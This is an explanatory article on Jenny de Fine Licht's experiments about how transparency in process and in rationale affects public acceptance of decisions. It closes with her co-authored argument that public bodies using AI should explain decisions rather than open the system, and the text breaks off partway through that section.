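# Jenny de Fine Licht's experiments on transparency and perceived legitimacy, and their use in her argument about AI

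## Why openness might raise or lower acceptance of a decision

Jenny de Fine Licht is a political scientist at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden who studies how the public reacts when politicians and officials make decisions openly. The university's staff page *Jenny de Fine Licht* lists her as professor of public administration. Her doctoral dissertation, *Magic Wand or Pandoras Box*, defended in September 2014, consists of five papers, each reporting an experiment in which people read about a public decision and then judged it. In 2020, she and Karl de Fine Licht applied this research to decisions that public bodies make with AI.

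De Fine Licht tested the common political assumption that people accept decisions more readily, and trust decision-makers more, when they can see how decisions are made. In her dissertation, she found that openness can raise acceptance but can also lower it, most clearly when the decision involves life and death. She also found that just giving people the reasons for a decision can work as well as more demanding kinds of openness, or better.

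Governments have acted for decades on the assumption that openness increases public support. De Fine Licht and Naurin (2010), in *Open Procedures and public legitimacy*, use the European Union as their example. After Danish voters rejected the Maastricht Treaty in the early 1990s, and French voters nearly did the same, the EU institutions began to publish ministers' votes, release more documents and broadcast meetings on the web. It is hard to establish whether this made Europeans think better of the EU, because too much else was changing at the time. Open government also has drawbacks for those who govern, and de Fine Licht, Naurin and colleagues (2011), in *Does transparency generate legitimacy*, identify the hope of public support as the main reason elites accept them.

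The 2010 paper, which de Fine Licht wrote with the political scientist Daniel Naurin, lists the mechanisms by which openness might raise or lower acceptance of a decision. A published version, *Open Decision-Making Procedures and Public Legitimacy*, followed in 2015.

### Perceived legitimacy

De Fine Licht and Naurin use "legitimacy" in the sociologist Max Weber's sense. Perceived legitimacy is the public's belief that the appointed decision-makers have the right to decide and that people should accept their decisions. Governments value it because people who believe this tend to comply voluntarily. Compliance alone is poor evidence of perceived legitimacy, since people also comply because they fear getting caught.

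Trust is related to perceived legitimacy but distinct from it. A resident who trusts the town council is more likely to regard its decisions as legitimate, but someone can think the councillors mediocre and still believe that an elected council has the right to set bus fares. Perceived legitimacy also differs from legitimacy in the moral sense. A corrupt council that hides its corruption well may have high perceived legitimacy, and will lose it when a journalist exposes the facts. De Fine Licht and Naurin point out that such a loss may be highly valuable from a normative point of view. An experiment in which openness lowers acceptance therefore does not by itself justify secrecy.

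In the experiments, the researchers ask narrower questions about procedure acceptance (how fair or acceptable people find how the decision was made), decision acceptance (how willing they are to go along with the decision itself), or trust in the institutions responsible.

### Process and rationale

Suppose a town council has to close one of its two public swimming pools. If it broadcasts the meeting where councillors debate the choice, or releases a full record later, it offers transparency in process. If it keeps the meeting closed but afterwards publishes the decision with the facts and reasons behind it (for example, the older pool needs a new roof and most school classes already use the other one), it offers transparency in rationale. A council that provides both kinds offers full transparency.

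The distinction comes from the political theorist Jane Mansbridge. In *A 'Selection Model' of Political Representation* (2008), she argues that demands for transparency are usually based on the assumption that voters and representatives have conflicting interests, so voters have to monitor representatives and punish them. If voters can choose someone competent and honest who already shares their goals, they can spend much less effort on monitoring.

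Mansbridge later co-edited *Negotiating Agreement in Politics* (2013), a report for the American Political Science Association (APSA). According to the report, transparency in rationale is in many cases all that citizens need, if the published reasons are the genuine ones. But they may not be genuine, and often citizens can find that out only by getting access to the process.

People can't always easily tell which kind of transparency they are getting. According to de Fine Licht and Naurin, parties in the Swedish parliament usually settle votes behind closed doors, then use the public debate in the chamber to defend positions they have already taken. Although the debate is live and open to anyone, people who watch it mostly hear the parties' rationale.

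### Why openness might raise acceptance

De Fine Licht and Naurin derive their positive mechanisms from three bodies of theory, which rest on quite different pictures of the citizen.

Agency theory, from economics, treats the public as a principal who hands over a task and officials as the agents who carry it out. The agents know far more than the principal about how well they are doing it. Residents cannot tell whether the councillors studied the maintenance figures or just protected the pool nearest their own homes. If residents can watch, they learn what the councillors did, and may become less suspicious and more willing to leave such decisions to the council. This mechanism depends mainly on transparency in process, because a calculating citizen can dismiss reasons given afterwards as mere talk.

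However, councillors who know they are being filmed can present themselves as more diligent or public-spirited than they are, and a calculating citizen knows this. Information from a journalist or a whistle-blower is harder to stage and so easier to believe, but it is also less likely to flatter the council. Agency theory is therefore a rather weak basis for expecting openness to win support.

Theorists of deliberative democracy assume that citizens take reasons as sincere and judge them on their merits. On this view, openness informs the public about the facts of the case and the arguments on each side. The better argument may persuade some residents that the council chose the right pool. Others will still disagree but come to respect what the other side had at stake, for instance when they hear that the surviving pool is the only one a wheelchair user can get into. De Fine Licht and Naurin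 think that transparency in process and transparency in rationale can both persuade people in this way. Respect for opponents is more likely to grow when people hear them speak for themselves, and a council's summary of its reasons could easily lose that effect.

The third body of theory is procedural justice, from social psychology. Researchers have found that people accept decisions more readily when they think the procedure was fair, even after taking the content of the decision into account. Impartiality, respectful treatment and a chance to speak all count towards fairness. Openness can increase acceptance in two ways. It can let people see that a procedure was fair, which requires transparency in process and helps only if the procedure looks fair. It can also make the procedure itself seem fairer, since most people think public bodies ought to be open. A careful explanation after the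 decision may also make the procedure seem fairer, because people feel that the council has treated them with respect.

If people take openness as a sign of fairness, the impression of openness could be enough to raise acceptance. De Fine Licht later found some support for this in *Transparency actually* (2013), which reports an experiment with 1,099 participants. Those who perceived the decision-making as open also judged it fairer and were more willing to accept the outcome. But their perceptions followed transparency cues, such as an outside source's statement about how open the process was, more than actual transparency, which had no direct effect on acceptance. The link between perceived openness and acceptance needs some caution because researchers cannot randomly assign perceptions, and people who like a decision may be inclined to call the process open for that reason.

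De Fine Licht's dissertation groups the ways openness might raise acceptance somewhat differently, under four headings. People may find openness fairer than secrecy, understand decisions better, or feel that they can hold decision-makers to account. Openness may also improve decisions, and people may come to trust a government that decides well.

### Why openness might lower it

Agency theorists usually assume that a dissatisfied principal can penalise the agent or rewrite the contract. Voters have elections, but these are poorly suited to the purpose, and a single pool closure will seldom decide one. A resident who watches the council close the pool and can do nothing about it may feel more powerless than a neighbour who never knew how the council reached its decision. In support of this frustration effect, de Fine Licht and Naurin cite research on voice, the opportunity to put one's view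 to the decision-makers. People react more strongly against having no voice when someone explicitly reminds them of it, and having a voice with little influence can provoke worse reactions than having none. Those studies concern speaking, so the idea that watching has the same effect is a plausible guess.

A simpler mechanism is disappointment. People may dislike what they see even if nobody has done anything wrong. When cameras were proposed for operating theatres in Britain, surgeons feared that patients would lose faith on discovering how often operations take place in a relaxed atmosphere with loud rock music playing. The surgeons may see the music as a way to stay alert through eight hours of work. Policy-making can disappoint people in the same way. Many picture it as an orderly path from a problem to the best available solution, while scholars describe officials muddling through in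 small steps, or holding on to a favourite solution until a suitable problem turns up. Acceptance can fall further among people who expected more, although those who already dislike the politicians tend to find their dislike confirmed whatever they see.

Politicians can disappoint the public even when they control what it sees, sometimes because they misjudge their audience. De Fine Licht and Naurin cite Swedish research in which members of parliament estimated voters' opinions, and the estimates were closer to the members' own opinions than to the voters' actual opinions. A recorded vote is also hard to present as something other than what it was. And some facts are unpleasant however well officials present them, above all when a decision involves a taboo trade-off, an explicit weighing of something sacred, such as human life, against something ordinary, such as money. Evidence from real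 institutions includes a comparison of countries by Bauhr, Grimes and Harring, which found that where corruption was relatively high, greater transparency went together with lower trust in institutions. This correlation does not establish which caused which.

People may also suspect that an open meeting is a performance. In a formal model by the political scientist David Stasavage, representatives who decide in public have an incentive to signal loyalty to their constituents, even when they privately know that another policy would be better. The public understands this incentive and stops taking public statements seriously, so it ends up less informed than before. Stasavage does not address legitimacy directly, but de Fine Licht and Naurin take his model to imply that confidence in both the decisions and the institutions would fall.

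There is good evidence that politicians behave differently in front of an audience. The APSA report cites a study of Swiss parliamentary transcripts in which members showed signs of listening to one another far more often in closed sessions than in open ones. It also quotes James Pearson, a former US senator, who recalled that members could change their minds in the old closed committees, whereas "nobody wants to admit in public that he was wrong". The real discussion may also move to private settings. After television cameras arrived at meetings of EU ministers, long private lunches were held first, and the former European commissioner Margot Wallström remarked that "we are gaining weight". This evidence is about how politicians behave. It doesn't show that ordinary citizens notice and think less of the decision as a result, which Stasavage assumes in his model.

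De Fine Licht and Naurin argue that transparency in rationale does not raise this suspicion, since the council explains itself only after it has decided. No audience distorted the discussion, but the council still writes its reasons for an audience, and a citizen who suspects a performance at the meeting could also suspect one in the press release.

### How a vignette experiment works

The list doesn't include estimates of how strong each mechanism is, and several could act on the same person at once. De Fine Licht therefore turned to vignette experiments, in which participants read a short scenario about a decision. The researcher randomly gives each participant one of several versions that differ in the feature under study, then asks everyone the same questions.

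For the swimming pool, one group might read that the council met in private and announced the closure without giving reasons. Another would read the same text with a paragraph of reasons added, and a third would read that residents could follow the meeting online. Each participant would then rate, for example, how fair the procedure was. The difference between two groups' average ratings estimates the average effect of changing the text.

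Random assignment justifies calling a difference between the groups an effect of what they read. Some participants trust politicians more than others, and some swim every morning, but chance decides who reads which version, so such differences tend to even out across groups of reasonable size. If the group averages then differ by more than chance would plausibly produce, the text is the likely cause. A survey comparing open towns with secretive ones cannot isolate the effect of openness in this way, because the open towns may also be richer or better run. *Transparency and trust* (2012), a Dutch dissertation by Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen, also uses experiments to get beyond correlations.

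The method measures only reactions to a text. Participants who say they would accept a decision might not accept it if they actually lost a swimming pool. They also read about the procedure because the researcher gave them the description, while most residents would never open the council's webcast. The researcher writes the councillors' behaviour into the scenario, so the experiment cannot show how real councillors would act differently if their meetings were open. Since the decision is normally the same in every version, it also cannot measure trust that builds over years because openness has led to better decisions.

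A difference between groups does not show how openness produced it. Readers who learn that a meeting was open may infer that the councillors had nothing to hide, or that the town is well run, and their ratings will reflect those inferences too. Comparing one experiment with another is harder still. De Fine Licht's early scenarios included a dispute over school rules, which upper secondary students judged for fairness, and a health care decision, after which adult citizens reported their trust in health care institutions. Random assignment supports the comparisons within each study, but the two studies differed in subject, participants and question, so a difference in their results cannot by itself show that the subject changed the effect of openness.

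## Open meetings or reasons given afterwards: which raises acceptance

De Fine Licht and Naurin, with their Gothenburg colleagues Peter Esaiasson and Mikael Gilljam, compared open meetings with reasons given afterwards in a vignette experiment about schools. They circulated it as a working paper in 2011 and published it in *Governance* in 2014 as *When Does Transparency Generate Legitimacy?* Upper secondary students read about a school conference, a meeting where the principal and representatives of the students and teachers decide the school's rules. The conference had to settle the rules on mobile phones in classrooms and on the right to make formal complaints against teachers. The participants had a clear interest in the outcome because both issues mattered in their everyday lives.

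The researchers wrote five versions of the story and gave each student one of them at random.

| Version | Access to the meeting | Reasons given | What the student read of the discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed without reasons | None | No | Nothing |
| Closed with reasons | None | Yes, after the meeting | Nothing |
| Unwatched camera | Web camera | Yes | Nothing |
| Visible deliberation | Web camera | Yes | Representatives appeal to common interests, acknowledge each other's good points and are prepared to change their minds |
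| Visible bargaining | Web camera | Yes | Representatives state demands, use threats and try to get a deal |

The students then rated how fair the procedure had been, a measure of procedure acceptance. All three camera versions also included reasons, so they offered full transparency, and no student read about an open meeting without an explanation. The researchers could therefore estimate the effect of adding a camera to an explanation, but not the effect of a camera alone.

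In their 2010 draft, de Fine Licht and Naurin report which differences were statistically significant, but not how large they were. Students rated the closed meeting without reasons as less fair than every other version. They rated visible deliberation as fairer than both the closed meeting with reasons and the unwatched camera. Ratings of the closed meeting with reasons, the unwatched camera and visible bargaining did not differ significantly.

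These results were preliminary, but de Fine Licht and colleagues drew the same conclusions in the working paper and the published article. According to the article's abstract, quoted on the governance website The Living Library, decision-makers may gain legitimacy "simply by justifying carefully afterward the decisions taken behind closed doors". An open process did better only when the representatives behaved much as theorists of deliberative democracy would like.

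Although three of the versions did not differ significantly, the camera may have had a small advantage that the experiment failed to detect. De Fine Licht and Naurin also do not list bargaining among the versions that deliberation significantly outscored, so the evidence that students preferred deliberation to bargaining is indirect. Deliberation, unlike bargaining, did better than a closed meeting with reasons.

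### Why reasons did so well

The students evidently gave weight to reasons given afterwards, whereas agency theory predicts that they would dismiss them as mere talk. Their ratings fit better with the idea that a good explanation persuades people or makes them feel respected, but the experiment can't separate these two mechanisms. The students were asked about the procedure, which perhaps favours the respect explanation, but a student who found the new phone rule sensible might also have judged the conference's procedure more generously.

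In the school experiment, the option of watching by camera had no detectable further effect once students had been given reasons. There was good reason to expect more, since people who value openness in itself might welcome the option of watching even if they never use it. In *Latent transparency and trust in government*, Grimmelikhuijsen, Piotrowski and Van Ryzin (2020) suggest something similar to explain why earlier experiments on openness and trust had mixed results. Citizens may highly value the mere possibility of access, they suggest, even if they react badly to the information itself. Perhaps the reasons had already met the students' wish for openness, but the researchers would have needed a version with a camera and no reasons to check this.

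The bargaining version provides only weak evidence about disappointment. Students who read the threats and demands still rated the procedure fairer than a closed meeting without reasons. But they had also received reasons, which could explain the whole difference. The extract may have had no effect, or slightly reduced goodwill towards the conference.

The result for visible deliberation is the experiment's best evidence for transparency in process. De Fine Licht and Naurin conclude that an open process raises acceptance more than reasons alone if people receive information from it and like the behaviour they see. This fits both the procedural justice mechanism and the deliberative idea of growing respect for opponents. But the result could also arise because an extract full of rational arguments gives readers more reasons to think about than one full of demands. A longer and better explanation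 issued after a closed meeting might have worked just as well.

Schools and governments would also find this version hard to reproduce. The researchers wrote the deliberation, but real representatives may listen to one another less when they have an audience, as the study of Swiss parliamentary transcripts suggests.

Sweden's constitution has guaranteed public access to official documents since the 18th century. De Fine Licht and Naurin report that officials have responded by settling a good deal orally, because whatever they write down may become public. Ingabritt Ahlenius argued in the newspaper *Dagens Nyheter* in 2004 that Swedes have "the right to examine empty cabinets". In 1994, a commission investigated how far Sweden's defence authorities had cooperated with NATO during the Cold War, despite official neutrality. It had to go to London for some of the most important documents because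 the Stockholm archives did not have them.

A school can publish its reasons and install a camera, but it can't ensure that the camera will record people changing their minds.

### Accepting the procedure and accepting the decision

The researchers asked about the procedure, so their results do not show whether reasons made students more willing to go along with the decision. A student may think the conference treated everyone fairly and still resent the phone rule.

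Two of the researchers, Esaiasson and Gilljam, later came to doubt that step. In an article written with Persson and colleagues, they agree that people value procedures they see as fair, but argue that democratic governments can do little to win acceptance for policy decisions by improving procedures. They put more weight on whether people like the outcome.

De Fine Licht examined decision acceptance in *Transparency actually*, the experiment that found a gap between actual and perceived openness. If a town council publishes full minutes of its budget meetings but a local newspaper calls it secretive, the minutes are actual transparency and the newspaper's remark is a transparency cue. De Fine Licht's results suggest that the remark would influence how open residents think the council is more than the minutes would.

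Actual openness had no direct effect on decision acceptance. It could still have an indirect effect if people noticed that a process was open, thought better of it and became more willing to accept the result. But their impressions of how open the process was depended largely on things other than its actual openness. De Fine Licht concludes that governments will find it difficult to increase acceptance through transparency reforms, because people judge political decisions mostly on grounds other than how those decisions were actually made.

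The experiment found only a correlation between perceived openness and acceptance, so a government that persuaded people of its openness might not make them more willing to accept a tax rise. The finding therefore does not justify advertising openness and worrying less about practising it. A cue can also be false, and people may find that out.

Telling students about a web camera is much like giving them a cue, yet it had no detectable effect on their ratings. This may be because they were compared with students who had already received an explanation and may have considered the conference fairly open as a result. They also learned about the camera from the story itself, while the cues in *Transparency actually* included statements from outside sources. The deliberation extract did change students' ratings of fairness, but people can think better of a procedure after seeing it without being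 more inclined to accept its outcome.

### Reasons and procedures at three Dutch regulators

*Can decision transparency increase citizen trust in regulatory agencies?* (Grimmelikhuijsen, Herkes and colleagues, 2019) extended the distinction between process and rationale from politics to regulation. The researchers recruited 1,546 people in the Netherlands who reasonably matched the adult population in age, sex and education. About 500 people read about each of three agencies: the Authority for the Financial Markets, the Inspectorate of Education and the Health Care Inspectorate. The agencies paid for the data collection, and the researchers asked senior inspectors to correct the scenarios to make them realistic.

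For each agency, a control group read only a short description of its purpose. Everyone else also read a two-part story. In the first part, a lender, a school or a nursing home had broken the rules, and the agency gave it a year to improve instead of punishing it. In the second, the agency imposed a heavy sanction. One group learned only that the agency had made this decision. A second group also read about the process, including elements such as hearings. A third also read the main reason, which was to protect vulnerable customers, clients or pupils, and a fourth read about both the process and the reason. All participants then answered nine questions about the agency's competence, concern for the public and integrity, and the researchers combined the answers into a single trust score.

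Participants who read about the decision trusted the agency more than the control group did. The effect was small, with differences between the versions accounting for about 2% of the variation in trust. It was statistically significant for the education and health inspectorates but not for the financial authority, where the estimates were also positive.

With the three agencies combined, people who read the reason did not trust the agency significantly more than people who read the other versions of the story. If reading the reason made no difference compared with the other versions, chance would still produce a gap at least this large more than half the time.

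Grimmelikhuijsen and colleagues suggest that information about a decision reduces the psychological distance between citizens and an agency. People who know nothing specific about an agency may fall back on stereotypes of wasteful government, and concrete details give them something else to judge it by. This is plausible, but the details also reflected well on the agency, which had caught an offender, tried leniency and then acted. Most people already agreed with punishing the lender and the nursing home, so their trust may have risen because they approved of what the agency did. No version described a decision that made the agency look careless or unfair.

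The school experiment had no equivalent control group, since even the students in the least open version learned what the conference had decided. The fairest comparison is between people who learned only the decision and people who also learned the reasons. The students gave clearly higher ratings when they had reasons. Among the Dutch participants as a whole, learning only the decision raised trust about as much as the fuller versions did.

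The exception was the education story, where people who read only the Inspectorate of Education's reason for the sanction trusted the inspectorate more than those who read the other three versions. A difference that large would occur by chance less than 2% of the time. Grimmelikhuijsen and colleagues explain this with the theory of motivated scepticism, that people examine an argument more closely when they dislike its conclusion. The sanction was a large fine that would reduce the school's budget and could harm its pupils. Participants agreed with it less than with the sanctions in the other two stories, and were more inclined to see the decision as a difficult trade-off. They may have wanted an argument for fining a school, though most had little need of one for punishing a lender.

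The same theory could explain why reasons mattered to students who had a personal interest in rules about phones and complaints. This is a conjecture, because the researchers arrived at it after seeing the results and did not deliberately vary how controversial the decisions were. The comparison is also imperfect, because it sets people who read only the reason against everyone else who read the story, including those who read the reason together with the process. The result also appeared at only one of the three agencies.

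The experiments' results agree more closely on the value of showing the process. Dutch participants who read about hearings did not trust the agencies noticeably more than those who read a reason, just as filming a meeting that participants did not watch worked no better than giving an explanation. But the Dutch participants read only a description of hearings, not an extract in which people argue and give ground, so the researchers did not test the effect of seeing deliberation. They also cite a 2018 article by Porumbescu and Grimmelikhuijsen in which information about a decision-making procedure increased trust in local government.

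Students in the school experiment rated the fairness of the procedure, and they rated it higher when deliberation was visible than when the meeting was closed and reasons were given. Grimmelikhuijsen and colleagues therefore oversimplify on both counts when they summarise the experiment as showing that reasons increase decision acceptance while transparency in process does not.

The Dutch researchers suspect that openness helps agencies more when they operate at a distance from politicians, because people dislike watching political bargaining. If so, the financial authority should also have benefited, but it did not clearly do so. Only 28% of participants said they had a reasonably good idea of what the authority does, compared with 59% for the education inspectorate and 54% for the health inspectorate. The researchers suggest that financial supervision may be too technical, and too far from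 most people's daily problems, for a short account of one decision to make the agency feel much closer to them.

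## When openness lowers trust: health care priorities and policy area

Openness tended to raise ratings of fairness in the school experiment, but in de Fine Licht's health care experiment, people who read how a decision was made trusted health care institutions less than people who read only the decision. She presented the study in Chicago in 2010 and published it in 2011 as *Do We Really Want to Know?* She changed "the negative effect" of transparency in the conference paper's title to "the potentially negative effect" in the published article's, which is closer to what one experiment can support.

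### Fertility treatment or psychiatric care

Ordinary citizens read a newspaper article about priorities in health care. In the article, money was short, and the authorities had decided to stop paying for in vitro fertilisation (IVF) and to expand psychiatric services for adolescents. De Fine Licht varied whether doctors or politicians made the decision, whether they first consulted a citizens' advisory panel, and whether the article presented the decision positively or negatively. A control group read about the decision but not about who had made it or how.

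De Fine Licht and Naurin report that the control group trusted health care institutions most afterwards. The difference was statistically significant even when compared with people who had read a favourable article about a decision with citizen participation. Writers on health care priorities often recommend that authorities set priorities explicitly, arguing that the public will then accept hard decisions more readily.

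Everyone learned that IVF patients would lose their funding, so dislike of that outcome cannot by itself explain the difference. The result doesn't show that the public prefers secrecy, because the control group's article left out the procedure rather than saying that the authorities had decided in secret. People who learn that officials shut them out may react quite differently.

### Why an explicit trade-off offends people

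De Fine Licht and Naurin explain the result with the theory of taboo trade-offs. *Taboo Trade-offs*, by the psychologists Fiske and Tetlock (1997), starts from four models that people use to organise their dealings. In communal sharing, members of a group take what they need and nobody keeps count. In authority ranking, precedence depends on rank. In equality matching, people return like for like, as when neighbours take turns driving the children to school. In market pricing, people compare everything on a single scale, usually money. A meal can belong to any of these models. A restaurant guest pays the bill and a dinner guest invites the host back, but a son who asks his mother for the bill after a family dinner insults her.

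People can usually make trade-offs within one model without much trouble. Trade-offs between models are harder, partly because there is no common scale. People can still choose between things that are hard to compare, such as apples and oranges, but comparing across models can also damage a relationship. Fiske and Tetlock describe this as "to compare is to destroy". If someone seriously works out how much money a friendship is worth, other people will doubt that this person is a friend at all.

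People nevertheless make such trade-offs all the time. Parents do not spend everything they own on their children's safety, and governments do not spend everything they have on safer roads. People don't notice these choices because they are routine. When someone makes one explicit, Fiske and Tetlock expect observers to get angry, judge that person callous or even insane, and want them punished. They expect the strongest reaction when someone applies market pricing to a matter of communal sharing, such as a human life.

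Officials with limited budgets cannot avoid these trade-offs, so they have a motive to hide them. The tactics Fiske and Tetlock describe include little-known committees, vague appeals to shared values, delay and buck-passing. They cite a laboratory study by Tetlock and Boettger in which participants played drug regulators deciding whether to approve a drug that would save hundreds of people but kill others. Participants who had to answer publicly for the decision were much keener to postpone it for a year, even though the researchers had told them that a safer drug would almost certainly not appear in that time. Fiske and Tetlock conclude that reasoning honestly and openly about the trade-offs is probably the least effective way to keep the peace.

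The theory can explain the health care result if people think of care for the sick as something a community shares according to need. The control group could attribute the cut to a tight budget. The other participants read about particular people who had weighed patients' needs against that budget, and the description of the procedure may have made that trade-off harder to ignore.

### Taboo or tragic?

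However, choosing between IVF and adolescent psychiatry also means choosing between two groups of patients. Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000), in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, call a choice between two sacred things a tragic trade-off, and found that people judge it by almost the opposite standard.

They gave 228 participants a story about Robert, a hospital administrator who could save Johnny, a five-year-old who needed a liver transplant. In the taboo version, the operation would cost a million dollars that the hospital could otherwise spend on equipment and salaries. In the tragic version, another sick boy also needed the only available liver. Robert either found the decision easy and made it quickly, or found it very difficult and thought about it for a long time. Participants then judged his decision, and the researchers combined their answers into an outrage score from 1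 to 7.

| Robert's choice | Outrage after a quick, easy decision | Outrage after a long, difficult decision |
|---|---|---|
| Johnny or the money: he saves Johnny | 1.51 | 3.43 |
| Johnny or the money: he keeps the money | 5.14 | 5.71 |
| Johnny or another boy: average for both outcomes | 4.37 | 3.18 |

Thinking for a long time made Robert look worse when he was choosing between a child and money, especially if he then saved the child, but better when he had to choose between two children. The story always presented a quick decision as an easy one, so participants may have been reacting to Robert's attitude more than to how long he took. Even so, the results suggest that openness about careful deliberation could help officials who face a tragic choice.

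De Fine Licht and Naurin say that health care priorities may involve both kinds of trade-off. Participants who thought mainly of infertile couples and troubled teenagers would have seen a tragic choice, and consulting a citizens' panel should have reassured them. Those who thought mainly of the budget would have seen a taboo one. Trust was low even after the favourable participatory article, which fits a taboo trade-off better but does not prove that participants saw it that way. The experiment by Tetlock and colleagues offers only indirect guidance, because it compared quick decisions with slow ones rather than a described decision-maker with an unmentioned one.

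What counts as taboo also depends on the audience. In another experiment, Tetlock and colleagues asked members of student political groups about buying and selling things such as votes, human organs and adoption rights. Liberals, conservatives and socialists were outraged, but libertarians barely objected. Liberals also objected more than conservatives to paying for medical and legal services. Some of the groups were small (12 libertarians and 14 socialists), but the differences were large. A health care budget may therefore offend some citizens and seem routine to others.

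### Other explanations for the health care result

Participants may have disliked the people they read about. Someone who distrusts politicians could lose trust in health care after learning that politicians had cut a treatment. De Fine Licht's design partly guards against this, because in other versions doctors decided or citizens had a say, and dislike of politicians alone would not explain low trust after an article about doctors. But trust could still fall for reasons that don't involve a taboo. The control group was free to imagine whichever decision-maker it liked best, so any real one might disappoint by comparison. Naming someone also gives readers a person to blame for the lost treatment.

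The control group also had less to read. A longer article keeps readers thinking about a painful subject for longer and gives them more to object to. A control article of equal length, filled out with neutral facts about the clinics, would separate the effect of length from that of the procedure. Length alone is unlikely to explain the result, because in the Dutch regulator experiment reading more did not lower trust, although the stories there were flattering.

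Frustration could also have played a part, if reading about politicians or a citizens' panel reminded participants that they had no say themselves. All these reactions could also follow a decision in which no lives are at stake, such as closing a library. If the taboo is responsible, openness should work less well for life-and-death decisions than for routine ones.

### A library and a road

De Fine Licht (2014), in *Policy Area as a Potential Moderator of Transparency Effects*, tested that prediction with 1,032 participants. She compared culture and leisure, an example of routine priorities, with traffic safety, where decisions implicitly concern human life and well-being. According to the IBM Center for The Business of Government (2014), a research centre that writes for public managers, the authorities in the culture and leisure case closed a library to fund a non-profit organisation.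 In the traffic safety case, they built pedestrian crossings instead of traffic barriers.

Some participants read a version with no transparency, and others read one where the decision-makers explained their reasons afterwards. In the most open version, the public had access to the process while the decision-makers were still at work. Participants rated how fair the procedure was and said whether they would accept and obey the decision or protest against it. The IBM Center describes the public as "involved" in the most open version. If participants understood it that way, that version offered them a voice as well as transparency.

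Openness could raise acceptance, but De Fine Licht found that its effect differed between the two policy areas by more than chance would produce, which makes policy area a moderator. After the most open version of the library decision, participants accepted the closure even if they disagreed with it. They were more willing to protest after the most open version of the traffic decision than when the decision-makers had only given reasons afterwards.

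This supports the prediction, but in a weaker form than the health care experiment might suggest. De Fine Licht claims that transparency is "less effective" where life or well-being is at stake. She warns of a risk of negative effects but also concludes that transparency can increase perceived legitimacy even when decisions are difficult. According to the IBM Center for The Business of Government, she considers full or partial transparency better than none. In the health care experiment, by contrast, even a favourable account of the procedure did worse than no account.

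Part of the discrepancy may come from differences in the questions asked. The health care participants reported their trust in institutions, while the later participants judged a single decision and said how they would likely respond to it. Willingness to protest is also an ambiguous sign of low perceived legitimacy. People who see a decision being made may protest because they think they can still change it, while people who learn of it afterwards may think it is too late to do so.

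The traffic decision is also an odd example of a taboo trade-off. Crossings and barriers both protect people, so choosing between them looks closer to Tetlock's tragic trade-off, although money is the reason for having to choose. A library and a road also differ in many ways besides the danger to life. For example, residents may think they know as much as anyone about whether a library is worth keeping, but expect engineers to decide where barriers should go. With one decision in each area, the experiment can show that openness worked differently for these two decisions, but it would take several decisions of each kind to show that life and death made the difference.

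### Evidence from later experiments

In *Can Transparency Foster More Understanding and Compliant Citizens?*, Gregory Porumbescu, Maria Cucciniello and colleagues again compared routine policies with policies that involve taboo trade-offs. They varied the policy area and how they presented the information. Participants understood a policy better when the information was easier to follow. Better understanding made them more willing to comply with quality-of-life policies, but it made no difference for policies involving sacred values such as safety, security and health, as Bocconi University reports in *When policy transparency pays*.

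This independently supports the idea that policy area matters, but in the sacred areas openness brought neither a benefit nor a loss. The link between understanding and compliance is also only a correlation.

By contrast, *Wheeling and dealing behind closed doors* reports a survey experiment in which secret negotiations reduced public support for international trade agreements, whatever the agreements contained. Secrecy also reduced support for environmental agreements, even though the IBM Center lists environmental quality with health care among the areas where budget decisions can involve taboo trade-offs. But an environmental treaty need not put a monetary value on anyone's life, so knowing that a decision concerns the environment may not help much in predicting whether people will see a taboo trade-off in it.

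De Fine Licht concluded from the library and traffic decisions that officials can justify their decisions and gain the benefits of transparency "while avoiding potential costs". This conclusion is hard to reconcile with the taboo explanation, because a candid list of reasons may make a trade-off most explicit. For instance, officials might write that barriers would have cost too much for the number of lives they would save. On Fiske and Tetlock's theory, that sentence should offend people more than an open meeting where nobody mentions the price.

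Officials could avoid the problem by wording their reasons in more comfortable terms. Fiske and Tetlock give the example of a workplace safety agency declaring that it would never put a price tag on life, while accepting some deaths to spare businesses the cost of regulation. But Mansbridge's case for transparency in rationale depends on the published reasons being the real ones. Fiske and Tetlock also doubt that officials in a democracy can hide such trade-offs for long, because groups that lose out have good reason to expose them and opposition politicians can win votes by doing so.

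## From the experiments to AI: explain decisions rather than open the system

In *Artificial intelligence, transparency, and public decision-making* (2020), Karl and Jenny de Fine Licht apply the research on transparency to decisions that public bodies make with AI. Their article is theoretical and reports no new experiment. Many researchers had called for opening AI's "black box" to make decisions fairer and more reliable. The de Fine Lichts ask what would lead the public to accept the decisions, and conclude that a public body should normally explain them rather than open the system to everyone.

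They borrow an example from the comedy show *Little Britain*. An official types in a claimant's details, waits a moment and says, "Computer says no." The claimant knows the decision but not the reason. The scene would become more absurd if the official showed the claimant an inscrutable algorithm on her screen and said that this was the whole process.

### Three phases of an AI decision

The de Fine Lichts divide the process into setting goals, coding and use. One of their examples is a large renovation project in which AI chooses which buildings to renovate first. In the first phase, decision-makers settle what the system should aim for and which data it may use. The system might consider when each building was last renovated and where it would be most cost-effective to begin. These criteria can favour different buildings, so the decision-makers have to decide how much weight to give each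 criterion. That choice is often highly political, because they have to state their priorities precisely for a computer to use them.

In the coding phase, programmers select and clean the data that train the system. Someone also has to decide how accurate the system must be, and whether it may be less accurate for some groups than for others. Few politicians can check this work themselves. Once the system is in use, it may decide on its own or, more plausibly, make recommendations to an official who formally decides. If problems are found at this stage, those involved may have to return to the goals or the code.

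| Phase | What transparency in process would disclose | What transparency in rationale would disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Setting goals | The decision-makers' deliberations about goals and weights | Why, for example, a building's last renovation date counts for more than cost |
| Coding | The programmers' deliberations, the training data and the test data | Why the programmers chose these data and methods |
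| Use | The source code and records of how officials use the system | Why one building came before another, and who is responsible for the decision |

Full transparency would disclose everything in both columns. The de Fine Lichts define transparency in rationale more broadly than Mansbridge does. They include the name of whoever is accountable and allow a short narrative of how the decision was reached. This makes their proposal easier to defend, partly because it already discloses a little about the process.

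### Four arguments for opening the system

The de Fine Lichts think there are better arguments for full transparency than the ones its supporters have used so far. They set out four of these arguments and reply to each.

The first is that officials and programmers will make better decisions if they know the public is watching. The de Fine Lichts reply that programmers would have to simplify the code greatly for the public to understand it. Simple code is easier to game, and companies would have less reason to innovate. This reply is rather weak, since a government can publish code that most people cannot read, and the few who can may still find a mistake. The de Fine Lichts have a stronger reply for the first two phases. People who design an AI system need to ask many "stupid" questions and change their minds, which is hard in front of an audience. They may also need to correct a faulty system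 quickly, which publicity can slow.

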